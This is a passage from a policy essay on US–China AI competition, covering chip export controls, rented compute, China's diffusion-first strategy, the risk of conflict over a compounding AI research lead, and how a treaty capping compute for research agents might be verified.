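The case for denying chips to China is strongest if AI research is about to depend on them. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, expects Huawei's 2027 production to provide only 4 per cent as much computing power as NVIDIA's, because China cannot buy the best chip-making machines. IFP adds that Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so any chips America sells increase China's total instead of replacing Chinese ones. It says China will keep building its own chip industry whether or not America sells to it. It also says that a lead in inference compute could become the key to a lead in AI once AI systems speed up AI research. On this view, export controls could become more valuable than their modest effect so far suggests.

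The immediate effect of the new rule may be small. Miller cites estimates that rented chips supply a fifth of the AI computing power that Chinese technology companies use, while the share is more than a third by ChinaTalk's figures. If these companies lost all their rented chips and replaced none, the gap would widen by a factor of 1.25 to 1.6. With efficiency tripling each year, that would add one to two months to the lag. Companies that train their best models on rented chips would lose much more than the average.

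Huang makes the opposite case. He argues that export bans protect Chinese chipmakers from competition, so they will earn more, improve faster and eventually sell to the rest of the world. He also argues that if Chinese developers build on American chips, they will depend on American technology. NVIDIA would gain from selling to China, but that does not make his argument wrong. The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rule to cost NVIDIA $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

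By holding up H200 deliveries, China gave up computing power that its developers wanted in order to avoid depending on American chips. That suggests the influence Huang describes would be real, but also that China will not let the United States have much of it. The decision also weakens IFP's prediction that American sales would have little effect on China's chip industry, since the Chinese government evidently thought imports would reduce demand for domestic chips.

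Renting would give the United States more influence than selling, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer, whereas a chip sold to China can't be taken back. Renting also lets the owner see roughly how much computing power a customer uses. Miller notes that some analysts had defended rentals for this reason, but that the Trump administration did little to develop them as leverage. Under the new rule, officials could still do so by licensing some rentals and refusing others.

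### Putting use first

A country could also decide that using good models throughout its economy matters more than having the best one. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, describes China's approach this way. The approach is attractive to a country short of chips, because a model four months behind the best can do much of the same work in factories, offices and hospitals. The country also avoids paying for most of the failed experiments at the frontier. H20s are good for running models, though poor for training them. Open models also help, because any company can adapt them.

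This policy works well as long as the frontier stays close. If the best research agents remain private and the lead compounds, a country that relied on following others would have less and less to learn from. Widespread use also competes with research for chips, although the revenue from it can pay for more of them. China may not be committed to this approach. Epoch AI sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that China wants to push harder towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

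### The fear of a decisive lead, and agreements to slow down

Chan and colleagues warn that a state might attack a rival to prevent a decisive lead. If a lead compounds, the weaker state's position gets worse every month, so it has a reason to act early. Short of war, it could sabotage data centres, steal models or cut off materials. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures against the November restrictions, days before its suspension of a ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States was due to expire. The concentration of advanced chip-making in Taiwan gives both countries an especially dangerous target.

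Each government's beliefs about the lead matter most here. The evidence does not settle whether automated research will compound, so a state could attack to prevent a decisive advantage that would never have existed. Secrecy makes such a mistake more likely. CSIS expects China to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses, and thinks the United States might not discover a major Chinese advance until one or two years later. American companies' private models create the same problem for China. Denying China chips could add to the fear by widening the gap, while selling them could reduce the fear but strengthen a rival.

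An agreement to limit the pace of automated research would address this fear. Neither country would have to rely on a guess about how fast the other could accelerate, and both would have more time to find out whether their systems were safe. Computing power is a natural target for limits because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. A treaty could, for example, cap the number of chips that each developer uses for research agents without restricting the chips that serve ordinary customers.

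Verification would be difficult. The 90 per cent interval for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is more than Anthropic's entire supply at the end of 2025. Inspectors would also have to distinguish research agents from customer service, which is hard because both use inference compute on the same machines. Location checks like NVIDIA's and records of who rents each data centre would help inspectors estimate the number of smuggled chips. METR's stay at Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine how a company uses its computing power, at least when the company invites them.

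How much cheating an agreement could tolerate depends on the strength of the research loop. In the earlier illustration, a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips needed a head start of about two years to win, even when software progress sustained its own acceleration. A secret project of that size would therefore have to stay hidden for about two years, which is at the upper end of CSIS's guess about how long China could conceal an advance. A project with half the rival's chips would have to stay hidden for only 11 months. An agreement could still work despite some undetected smuggling, but not if a hidden programme were close in size to the declared ones.

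So far the two governments have promised little of this kind. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account. The United States had not yet published its own account.
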